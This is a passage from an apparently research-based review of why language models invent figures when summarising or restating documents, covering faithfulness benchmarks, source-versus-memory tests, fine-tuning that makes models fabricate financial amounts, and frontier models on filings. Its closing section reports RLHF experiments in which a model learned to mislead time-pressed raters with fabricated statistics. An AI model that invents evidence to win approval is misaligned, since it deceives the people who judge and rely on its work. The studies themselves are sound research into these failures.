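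One possible explanation is that reasoning models write longer summaries. A summary with more statements has more chances to contain an error, and the 20% limit still allows long summaries of long documents. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so readers can check whether the models with high error rates also write longer summaries. If they do, errors per statement would be a fairer measure than errors per summary.

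Reasoning models may also add their own conclusions, because they have had a lot of training in making inferences, even though Vectara's prompt forbids them. For example, the processor manual refers to a group of pins as "BTMODE[4:0]", meaning pins 4 down to 0. A summary might say that five pins set the order in which the device tries its start-up modes. The passage never gives that count, but it follows from the numbering, so the number is supported by the usual test, though it arguably breaks the instruction not to infer. If the summary also said that the device starts in two seconds, that number would be invented.

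One objection to the finding is that HHEM might flag both statements, which would make a model that draws valid conclusions look worse than one that copies sentences. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in tests of this kind, since a system could avoid hallucinations altogether by copying parts of the article.

False alarms probably don't explain the whole gap, though. To bring Gemini 3 Pro's rate down from 13.6% to 3.3%, about three quarters of its flagged summaries would have to be sound. On FaithBench, the open version of HHEM wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the sound summaries, and its main problem was missing errors. That evidence is limited because it comes from short articles, older models and a different version of HHEM. To settle the question, people would have to read a sample of the flagged summaries and sort the valid inferences from the errors. Outsiders can't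 do this with Vectara's own test material because the articles are private.

### How many of the errors are numbers

None of these scores shows how often a summary contains an unsupported number. Vectara breaks down its launch results by subject, difficulty and length, but not by type of error. The FACTS judges pass or fail each response as a whole. FaithBench's labels distinguish harmful additions from harmless ones, but don't distinguish numbers from names or motives.

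The business descriptions that Tamber and colleagues tested come closer to the problem, because the model has to turn separate database fields into prose. They took the records and human annotations from the RAGTruth dataset. FaithJudge flagged 77 of 150 descriptions by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 19 of its 150 summaries of RAGTruth articles. For GPT-4o the counts were 30 and 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer flagged descriptions than summaries, 6 compared with 14. The results don't show how many of the flagged descriptions contained a wrong figure.

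Studies that do sort errors by type report very different shares of numerical errors. These were at most about a quarter of the newly found errors in *Retromorphic Testing*, but at least 42% of the confirmed errors in the cardiology answers. Clinical guidelines contain many thresholds, while a news article may contain only two or three figures, so neither share can be used to estimate a rate of numerical errors from Vectara's 3.3%.

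A hallucination rate for numbers would also need to divide the unsupported figures by all the figures in the summaries. Otherwise, a model that leaves most figures out of its summaries could have a low rate even if half the figures it included were unsupported.

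## Sources that contradict what the model remembers: a test with altered facts

When a model gives a wrong figure despite having a source, a common explanation is that it used a figure it remembered from training instead. If a report gives a company's revenue as $84 million, but the training data often gave it as $81 million, the model might write $81 million. Researchers test this explanation by altering documents to contradict what models know. Models do sometimes override the altered source, mostly when they answer questions about well-known facts. They almost never do so when they only have to restate the facts in front of them.

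Memory can't explain every invented figure. Roig's leases and field reports were made up, so the models that fabricated rents and deposits for them weren't recalling real ones.

### ClashEval: larger and larger alterations

The best early evidence comes from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which contains more than 1,200 questions on six subjects, each paired with a document that contained the answer. The answers were numbers in four subjects (drug doses, Olympic records, figures from news stories, and years) and names and places in the other two.

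The researchers first asked six models each question without the document, to find out what the model would say from memory. Then they supplied the document, both in its original form and with the answer altered. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors ranging from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o said 20 mg from memory. Its answers with the document were as follows:

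| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Across the dataset, too, the models adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the one they remembered. Their confidence also made a difference. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its remembered answer, its rate of adopting the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

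Wu and colleagues wanted models to catch errors in documents, so they counted adopting an altered value as a mistake. If the standard is faithfulness to the document, adopting the value is correct. They also usually told the model to use the document but didn't forbid it to use anything else, so rejecting a 300 mg dose didn't violate the instructions.

When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, which is the more relevant case for ordinary use, the six models kept their remembered answer only 4% to 7% of the time. Another 6% to 17% of answers matched neither the document nor the model's memory, and this group was larger for five of the six models. These rates include names and places, and some of the answers may have been refusals. So even in the study that people cite to show that memory can override a source, most errors on accurate documents had some other cause.

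GPT-4o made more mistakes with numbers than with names. When given an unaltered document, it correctly answered 99% of the questions about names, 92% of those about sports records and 86% of those about doses. Some of that gap could come from flawed questions, because GPT-4o also wrote them.

### Restating true, altered and fictional facts

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave models the simpler job of turning a set of one to nine facts into a sentence or two. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Slovakia, number of ministries, 15". The prompt required models to use only the facts given and to preserve all numbers, dates and values exactly.

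The facts came from questions that native speakers wrote about Czech and Slovak topics. For most sets of facts, the researchers made an altered version by replacing names, dates and numbers with others of the same type, and a fictional version by inserting made-up people and places. In total, 912 sets had original, altered and fictional versions. Nine open-weight models restated the facts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each output for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

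| Models | True facts | Fictional facts | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Four medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Three small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All nine | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Altered facts lowered the average score by 0.049 before rounding, about as much as if one in twenty altered outputs had lost a single point. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is far smaller than the effect of language. The small models averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

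Fictional facts lowered the score by 0.030. A model has no memory of a made-up town, so a conflict with memory can't explain that drop. More than half of the penalty for altered facts may therefore come from the input being unusual. Adding an instruction to write every fact as given, however false it seemed, didn't reduce the penalty.

In individual cases, models did replace a figure in the source with one they remembered. Llama 4 Scout, one of the medium models, received a set of facts that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and it wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because the date came before Kryl's birth. Other errors with figures didn't come from remembering a more accurate one. Given the fact that Slovakia has 15 ministries, the small model Tiny Aya wrote that Slovenia has 15. The study doesn't give a separate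 error rate for numbers. Its scores cover claims of every kind, and its error categories group wrong values with wrong names.

A limitation of this test is that the models may not have known these facts. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts because models are less likely to have seen them in training, but this also makes a conflict between the source and the model's memory less likely. When they asked the models to label each set as true, altered or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time. The three small models scored between 33% and 36%, about the same as random guessing.

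To deal with this, the researchers also grouped the scores by the model's own labels. The large models averaged 4.94 on sets they had labelled true and 4.92 on sets they had labelled altered. The medium models did slightly better on the sets they had labelled altered, as did two of the three small models. The small models' average was still lower on sets labelled altered (3.44, compared with 3.88 on sets labelled true), largely because the most faithful small model labelled 94% of the sets as true. This check helps, though a model can suspect that a date is wrong without remembering the right one. The study is good evidence about restating obscure facts and weaker evidence about famous ones.

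### A judge that exaggerated the effect

The researchers had first used a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. On the same outputs, its scores gave a penalty for altered facts of 0.177, more than three times the later judge's figure. The researchers compared both judges' scores with human scores to decide which judge to trust. On the agreement measure they used, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

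| Judge | Agreement with people, 540 outputs used to tune the prompt | Agreement with people, 108 new outputs | Penalty for altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 0.177 |

A judge's mistakes can distort the comparison if they are more common for either true or altered facts. Mistakes that affect both equally raise or lower both averages without changing the difference. DeepSeek could have produced the extra 0.128 by taking one point too many off 13 in every 100 altered outputs. The researchers couldn't have detected this from its overall record, because it came within one point of the human score on 81% of the first sample. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a clear effect of memory on the nine models.

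Kimi scored outputs 0.35 points higher than people did when the facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when they were altered. The 0.19-point difference in this bias is almost four times the 0.049 penalty, so at face value, people would have scored the altered facts slightly higher than the true ones. I would not conclude that, because the sample people scored deliberately included many poor outputs, which leave more room for disagreement.

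Even so, the penalty that remains is too small to separate from the judge's bias.

Nobody has established why the two judges leaned this way. Spotting false statements and marking them down isn't the whole explanation, since DeepSeek judged 45% of the altered sentences to be true. In other settings, a judge's memory clearly does affect its verdicts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judge models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. When they swapped the reference for a false one, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance. It often rejected candidates that plainly matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with what the judge would have answered.

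GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in the same test, so newer judges can be much better. But DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview is also a recent model, and its bias showed up only in the comparison with people.

### Answering a question and restating data

ClashEval asked models questions, while Kochelka and colleagues asked for a restatement. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested whether that difference matters by giving the same models the same facts in different tasks. When models only had to copy out the sentence that answered a question, they did about as well with a passage that contradicted their memory as with one that agreed. When they had to choose an answer using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its memory.

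A likely reason is that a question such as "In what year was the battle?" prompts recall with or without a document. When a model is asked to restate a document, there is no such question, and nearly every word of the output has a counterpart in the input.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) found a similar split with numbers. Ren changed well-known figures in tables, for example lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres so that Monte Rosa, at 4,634, became the higher mountain. When models had to look up a single cell, they gave the table's figure. On questions that compared two entries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the table in only 10 of 20 cases when the changes were small and 16 of 20 when they were extreme. All its other answers matched the real world. A model can therefore report a figure from a table correctly and still draw a conclusion from the one it remembers.

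Here the small changes led to more overrides, the opposite of what ClashEval found. But Ren used different facts for the two sets, and chose especially stable ones, such as the heights of mountains, for the small changes. With 20 questions in each set and a single run, the comparison can't show whether the size of the change caused the difference.

Unfamiliar facts can also cause errors even when the model doesn't substitute a remembered figure for the one in the source. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones, keeping the structure of each text and its questions. On questions that needed arithmetic, six of nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious versions, by 4.7 to 7.2 points, yet at most 2% of the wrong arithmetic answers reproduced the real-world figure. With every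 name changed, a model has fewer cues for recalling the original, so models might still substitute remembered figures in a text about a familiar company. Accuracy was lower when the researchers replaced only half of the names and figures, which leaves familiar and false details side by side.

Model size has two opposing effects. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?* and found that larger ones tended to rely more on memory when a prompt contained a false fact, such as a wrong capital city, followed by a question about it. Larger models have memorized more facts, so a false statement contradicts their memory more often. However, they also restate data more accurately, and in Kochelka's study the large models had the best knowledge of the facts and the smallest drop in performance when facts were altered.

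A model's release date explains less of the difference between ClashEval's results and Kochelka's than the task does. ClashEval's models are from 2024 and Kochelka's are mostly newer, but GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still showed a large gap on questions. Wording can matter more than size or date. Fouilhé and colleagues changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points when they replaced the question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of".

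### Attention heads that favour memory or the source

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it gives the answer in the source or the one it remembers. The main candidates are attention heads, some of which help the model copy from its source. In the simplest account, "context heads" promote the source's answer, "memory heads" promote the remembered one, and the stronger group determines the output. Researchers test this by strengthening, weakening or switching off individual heads and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers change.

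*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed earlier findings that adjusting certain attention heads changes how often a model gives the true answer instead of the false one in its prompt. It also found that the heads' influence varied by subject, especially in larger models, so a head that matters for capital cities may matter much less for other subjects. In models that handle images as well as text, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that attention heads tended to favour what the image showed, while other components called MLP layers reinforced what the model had learned in training.

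However, the division into two kinds of head doesn't hold up well. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off heads in Gemma-2b, a small model, while it answered questions about capital cities. Using prompts that contained a single false sentence, they picked out the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer. When a whole paragraph supported the false answer, removing two of those heads lowered its probability. Removing one of these two raised the probability by 0.13 in the first case and lowered it by 0.17 in the second.

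Switching off more heads didn't always have a larger effect. In a test meant to restore the remembered answer, switching off the three most effective heads raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that the same head can serve both memory and context, depending on what it receives from earlier layers.

This fits the behavioural results, in which a different task or wording could change whether a model answered from the source or from memory. The experiments establish that attention heads influence this in the models tested. Most of those models are small, and most of the text prompts concern names and places in short passages, so it is an extrapolation to say that the same heads determine whether a large model copies a revenue figure from a long report.

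## Financial summaries that fill in missing figures: a fine-tuning experiment

Financial summaries usually give revenue, growth and cash flow, so a model that has learned this form may supply all three even when the source doesn't. The invented figures then come from the learned form rather than from the source or anything the model remembers about the company. To test this, Li and Liu fine-tuned a small model, meaning they trained an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They then had the original model and two fine-tuned versions summarise 120 financial texts that contained no absolute figures, such as dollar amounts. The original included a currency amount in 1 of its 120 summaries (0.8%), compared with 116 (96.7%) for a version trained on financial prose and 108 (90.0%) for a version also trained on financial questions and arithmetic.

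These rates cover only numbers, unlike most published rates of unsupported claims. They are also the most reliable figures in the study. The source texts contained no absolute figures, and although some gave percentages, nobody can work out a dollar amount from percentages alone. Any currency amount in the summaries was therefore unsupported, and a program could find it by looking for a currency sign or code next to a number. When two people checked a sample of the summaries, they agreed on every one that came from these texts.

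### The models and the test texts

The original model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. Li and Liu fine-tuned it with QLoRA, a method that leaves the existing parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Each run took a few hours on one graphics card. They trained the "prose" model on 1,000 synthetic examples of summaries, lists of key points and lists of risk factors. They trained the "mixed" model on examples of that kind plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates.

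The full test had 240 texts, half with absolute figures and half without. Each half had 80 synthetic texts and 40 excerpts from 10-Ks, the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. The models ran at a temperature of zero.

Li and Liu sorted the unsupported content by how hard it is to detect:

| Level | Example | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | find a number with a currency marker |
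| 2, covert but explicit | "3.3 billion" | extract the number and look for it in the source |
| 3, covert and implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | understand the claim |

An unsupported percentage counts as level 3, although a reader would probably find "growth of 11%" as explicit as "3.3 billion".

### How well the detector worked

The automatic detector was reliable only for first-level, or overt, errors. Two annotators labelled a sample of outputs, and Li and Liu compared the detector's results with the labels on which both annotators agreed. The detector missed 1 of 88 overt errors, 34 of 73 second-level errors and 16 of 35 third-level errors. It recorded no second-level errors for the texts without figures, even though a summary containing "USD 3.3 billion" also contains "3.3 billion".

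At the third level, the original model had the highest rate, 17.9%, compared with 3.8% for the prose model. Li and Liu attribute this to false alarms, because the detector flagged phrases such as "remained stable" that the source had used. That is plausible, but it means the study doesn't support its claim that fine-tuning made models worse at every level. The other figures here are for overt errors.

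Even those results may include false alarms. On real filings that contained figures, the detector flagged 14 of the original model's 40 summaries (35%), but Li and Liu inspected flagged summaries and judged them faithful. They report that the model had restated the filing's figures in a currency format that the detector wrongly treated as invention. The same detector scored the fine-tuned models, so their rates on these filings could also be too high, but six of the seven false alarms in the annotators' sample involved the original model, which suggests otherwise. Even if all 14 flags had been correct, the original model's 35% would still be far below the fine-tuned models' 90% and 85%.

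Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives the mixed model's overall rate as 98%, while the tables give 90.8%. The original model's overall rate appears as both 5.4% and 5.8%, but the listed count of 15 in 240 is 6.3%. The paper refers in places to "original findings" and an expanded sample, so some of these figures are probably left over from an earlier draft. For the texts without figures, the percentages match the counts.

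### Template injection

One of the real texts was an excerpt from a filing by the chipmaker Nvidia. It said that Data Center revenue for fiscal year 2025 was up 142% and explained why demand had grown, but gave no amounts of money. The original model restated the 142% and added no figures. The fine-tuned models wrote something else:

| | Excerpt | Prose model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | not given | USD 1.3 billion | USD 1.3 billion |
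| Company growth | not given | 13% | 11% |
| Operating cash flow | not given | USD 1038 million | USD 1011 million |
| Data Center growth | 142% | left out | 14% |
| Data Center revenue | not given | left out | USD 1.1 billion |

The prose model also wrote that operating income fell "due to higher costs", and the mixed model wrote that net debt was stable. Neither claim has any basis in the excerpt.

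Li and Liu describe all the growth figures as distortions of the 142%, but strictly speaking, only the 14% is. The 13% and 11% are for the growth of the whole company, which the excerpt doesn't mention. The 14% might be a miscopy of 142%, since it has the same first two digits.

The other figures recur in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the mixed model's 240 summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of the prose model's. The original model never produced either amount. Li and Liu call this *template injection*, the insertion of memorised standard values regardless of the input.

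The temperature setting helps explain why the same amounts kept appearing. After fine-tuning, a summary nearly always included the words "operating cash flow of USD". When the source gave no amount, the most likely next number was often the same for every company, and at a temperature of zero the software always picked it. At a higher temperature, the invented amounts would probably vary more and be harder to spot for someone reading many summaries.

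The evidence that templates account for most of the invention is weaker than it looks. Li and Liu report that 84% of the prose model's summaries with a template phrase contained an overt error, while none of those without one did. But only four summaries had no template phrase. The list of phrases also includes "operating cash flow of USD", which will almost certainly introduce an invented amount when the source has none. The phrase can be harmless when the source does have one. All 80 of the prose model's summaries of synthetic texts with figures contained a template phrase, yet the detector found an overt error in only 47.

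Li and Liu don't say where in the training data the templates came from. One possible source is examples whose answers contain information missing from their inputs. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in synthetic financial questions, which often refer to a table or document that isn't included. It argues that training on such questions teaches a model to make up the missing premise. Its remedy is a classifier that predicts whether a question can be answered from the information it contains, so that developers can remove those that can't.

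Training examples without errors might also lead a model to invent figures. If every training summary correctly reports revenue and cash flow, the training data contains no example of a good summary that leaves them out. More generally, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain, and that researchers have done little to trace this to particular training examples.

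The narrow training may limit how far the result extends. Li and Liu say that the synthetic test texts closely resembled the training examples, and both fine-tuned models invented an amount every time those texts had no figures. On real filings without figures, which were less like the training examples, the prose model still invented an amount 90% of the time and the mixed model 70%. A company that fine-tuned on thousands of varied human-written summaries, some of them without any figures, might get a much better result.

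### Why invented numbers often start with 1

Li and Liu list eight currency amounts that the fine-tuned models repeated, and seven of them start with 1. In many real collections of numbers, small first digits are also more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit *d*:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This comes to about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* found a similar skew in a 22-terabyte collection of text used to train language models. It then tested whether models favour small digits even when those digits are no more common in the right answers.

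Their test had seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with answers chosen so that all ten digits appeared equally often. Six small open-weight models still produced too many small digits. For Mistral-7B, the family that Li and Liu used, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the output instead of 10%. The skew was stronger in the wrong answers, where the first incorrect digits closely followed Benford's law. In one example, a model asked for the last number in a list answered correctly when that number was 1.05, but picked 1.81 when the list ended "1.81, 8.26".

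The researchers traced the preference mainly to neurons in the models' later layers. Some neurons make a particular digit more likely in the output, and the overall strength of this effect for each digit correlated closely with the digit's frequency in the training text (a correlation of 0.95). Switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1 made the models write fewer 1s. This corrected between 0.2% and 5% of answers, depending on the model and task, but made some correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

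This is fair evidence that the preference causes a few errors in arithmetic. The researchers don't claim that the skew in the training text causes the preference, because they didn't train a model on text with a different mix of digits. They also didn't test summaries or other answers based on documents. Li and Liu's repeated amounts may simply reflect the numbers in their 1,000 or so synthetic examples. In any case, digit bias could only affect which number a model invents, and the original Mistral model invented almost none.

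Some invented numbers may therefore look statistically normal. Accountants use Benford's law to look for fraud, because people who fabricate accounts tend to use the digits too evenly. A set of invented figures with the usual surplus of 1s could pass that test.

### Did arithmetic training make the problem worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training in arithmetic "amplifies" the invention of numbers, because the overall rate rose from 82.5% for the prose model to 90.8% for the mixed one. The breakdown by type of text doesn't support such a general claim:

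| Texts | Original | Prose model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no absolute figures (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, no absolute figures (40) | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with figures (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real, with figures (40) | 35% (judged false alarms) | 90% | 85% |

The whole increase comes from synthetic texts that contained figures. On those, the prose model often reported the source's amounts correctly, while the mixed model nearly always included at least one amount that the detector flagged. On real filings of both kinds, the mixed model did slightly better, with 62 of 80 summaries flagged, compared with 72 for the prose model.

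The mixed model was also trained on 3,500 examples, compared with 1,000 for the prose model, so the difference between them could have come from the amount of training. To check, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial prose alone. Its overall rate was 64.6%, lower than both earlier models. Li and Liu conclude that the content of the mixed model's extra examples raised its rate, rather than their number.

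That control has a serious flaw, which Li and Liu partly acknowledge. On synthetic texts, the new model tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, and it did so in all 27 of the synthetic cases they describe. It mostly repeated figures from the source, which left little room for inventing others. Li and Liu accept that the 64.6% is too low for this reason, so the drop from 82.5% doesn't show better behaviour. But they also say the flaw doesn't affect the 26-point gap between this model and the mixed model, which can't be right because the gap is measured from the same 64.6%.

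The experiment also can't separate the effect of the calculations from that of 500 questions about financial concepts, because the mixed model's extra examples included both and no version had prose and calculations without the questions. The results do show that adding 2,000 calculations didn't eliminate the problem.

### Numerical competence and numerical restraint

The study's more useful idea is the distinction between numerical competence and numerical restraint. Competence is the ability to calculate correctly when a task calls for it. Restraint, which Li and Liu call "discipline", is the tendency to leave out a figure when the source doesn't supply one. They measure restraint as the share of summaries that contain no invented currency amount when the source text has no absolute figures. The original model scores 99.2% and the prose model 3.3%.

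To show that poor arithmetic wasn't the cause of the invented amounts, Li and Liu trained a separate model on calculations only and gave it 50 financial sums. It got 6% exactly right and 32% right to within 1%, while the original model got none right by either standard. They say this rules out "arithmetic incompetence" as the main cause. The evidence for that is weak, because the calculation model missed about two thirds of the sums by more than 1% and wasn't one of the models that wrote the summaries with invented amounts.

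Their other results are better evidence. The original model, which failed every sum, almost never invented an amount. The texts without absolute figures contained nothing from which to calculate a currency amount, so better arithmetic could not have produced a supported one.

Fine-tuning also improved the prose model at some tasks. On a 1-to-5 scale, its average score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for extracting risk factors. Its average for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, mainly because of invented figures. A developer who tested only extraction would have thought the model much improved. Each average covers only ten outputs, which were scored automatically.

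Li and Liu go further and call the two abilities "orthogonal", or independent of each other. A handful of versions of one model can't establish that, though research on other tasks also finds that the abilities can come apart. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that had less reasoning training, and found them worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions, even in mathematics. In one case, a reasoning model supplied the information missing from a maths problem and then solved it. (Training rewards that favour complete answers put a separate pressure on restraint.)

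Training can also make a model more restrained. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after another group had fine-tuned it to abstain. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, but it then attempted only 42.7% of the questions that did have an answer. The benchmark accepts answers from memory, which the fine-tuned model had learned not to give, so the low attempt rate is less of a drawback than it appears for someone who wants figures only from the documents.

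### Frontier models on financial documents

Li and Liu suggest that larger models might invent amounts less often, or might invent amounts that are more plausible for the company and so harder to detect. The 2026 studies of leading models in finance can't settle this directly, because none of them fine-tuned the models on financial prose. They describe the errors these models make as sold, and repeated template values are not among them.

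*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) used an LLM judge to score company profiles that four models had written from official filings. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 5 out of 5 for "source discipline" (not adding unsupported content), but only 3.7 and 4.0 respectively for numerical consistency. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, got 3.7 and 2.0 on the same two measures. The two Claude models therefore lost more marks for inconsistent numbers than for adding unsupported content. However, the scores cover only a few companies and don't count invented numbers, and the judge was Sonnet 4.6, which also scored its own profiles.

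*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies, using only official documents from the quarter in question. The task resembled the summaries that Li and Liu's models got wrong, because every memo had to include set sections and a table of six to eight key metrics, but the instructions prohibited unsupported figures. A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents.

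The documents contradicted between 1.2% and 1.8% of each system's claims. Most of these errors were numerical. Wrong values and wrong growth calculations together made up 1.2% to 1.3% of each system's claims. Each memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, so 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted claim.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, also made the opposite error. It wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure. In three sections of one memo about the retailer Home Depot, it reported growth in comparable sales as undisclosed, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. The other three systems made this mistake twice in total. An instruction to avoid unsupported figures may have caused GPT-5.5 to report figures as missing too often, but the study didn't include memos written without that instruction.

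The count of contradicted claims probably misses many invented numbers. If a memo gives a cash flow and the documents don't mention one, nothing contradicts it, so the program labels the claim "unverified". Between 5% and 11% of claims got that label, and Luo and colleagues don't count them as errors. Some of these unverified claims will be sound ones that the program couldn't match to a passage. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradicted claims they checked, but the paper still has placeholders instead of results for a similar check of "verified" claims, so we don't know how often the program passed wrong figures.

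When newer models get a financial figure wrong, it is usually a real figure attached to the wrong thing. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions to be answered from company filings. The models rarely miscopied a number. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% had digits and arithmetic that matched the filings but described the wrong company, period, unit or quantity. These included correct calculations from the wrong inputs. When asked how many shares in a games company the investment group Point72 held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

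Some of these errors began with the search step. In a separate test of the search method, six queries found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions. When the search misses the right figure, the model can either respond that it doesn't have it or use a similar figure from the passages it received.

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested that choice more directly. They asked eight models about Indian investment funds and supplied a single, vaguely labelled figure that was not the quantity requested. One question was about the net inflow into share funds, which is the money paid in minus the money taken out. The only figure supplied was "growth: 84955", the change in the funds' total assets. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is ten million), when the true figure was Rs. 29,329 crore.

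Seven of the eight models gave wrong answers in 69% to 90% of these cases. The seven included Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current model, and several small or older ones. The instruction to use any data provided encouraged the mistake. When three of the models received all the candidate figures with clear labels, they gave only 7 wrong answers out of 126, so they could usually pick the right figure when it was provided.

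The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was wrong in 30% of the cases with a single vague figure. In most of the others, it pointed out that the data didn't match the question or asked the user what they meant.

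## Rewards for complete and convincing answers: experiments in training

Developers usually finish a chatbot by training it on ratings from people or other models, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters like precise figures and don't check them, this training will favour invented numbers. This explanation is plausible and several experiments fit it, but none tests it on numbers alone.

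There is better evidence that training can reduce false claims. When researchers rewarded two small models only for answers without detectable errors, the models' rates of false claims and wrong answers fell by 39% to 54%. However, an invented number that no document contradicts still earns the full reward.

### How ratings become a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare or grade a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The original model then writes many answers, and developers adjust it so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely. If raters score some kinds of answer too highly and the reward model reproduces that mistake, training will make those answers more likely.

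Suppose a source reports that a company closed its Leeds office but gives no saving. One answer reads "The closure saved $3.2 million", and another reads "The source gives no figure for the saving." A rater who checks the source will reject the first answer. A rater in a hurry may prefer it, because it answers the question. If hurried raters prefer it 70% of the time and careful ones never do, the invented figure wins most comparisons unless at least 29% of the raters check. (These percentages are made up for illustration.)

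### Raters with three minutes to check

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used a reading-comprehension task in which Llama 2 7B, a small model even then, was given passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each passage came with a question that had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it.

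The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose the better of two models' responses. Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF. The readers could see the passage and earned twice as much for a correct verdict, but they had only three minutes per question, while reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes closer to 15 minutes.

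| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

The answers themselves did not improve. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reproduces the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Raters were wrong more often than chance with the task-specific reward model.

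Some of the arguments contained invented figures. One question, about open-access journals, asked what effect redirecting funds would have. Before RLHF, the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds, and defended it in general terms. After RLHF, it chose the same answer but added what looked like quotations, with gains of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

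The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Raters found the evidence it invented after RLHF more convincing, whereas some of what it invented before was nonsensical or irrelevant. The researchers give examples but no counts, so the experiment suggests that RLHF made invented evidence more persuasive but doesn't show that RLHF made it more common.

### A dispute about the experiment

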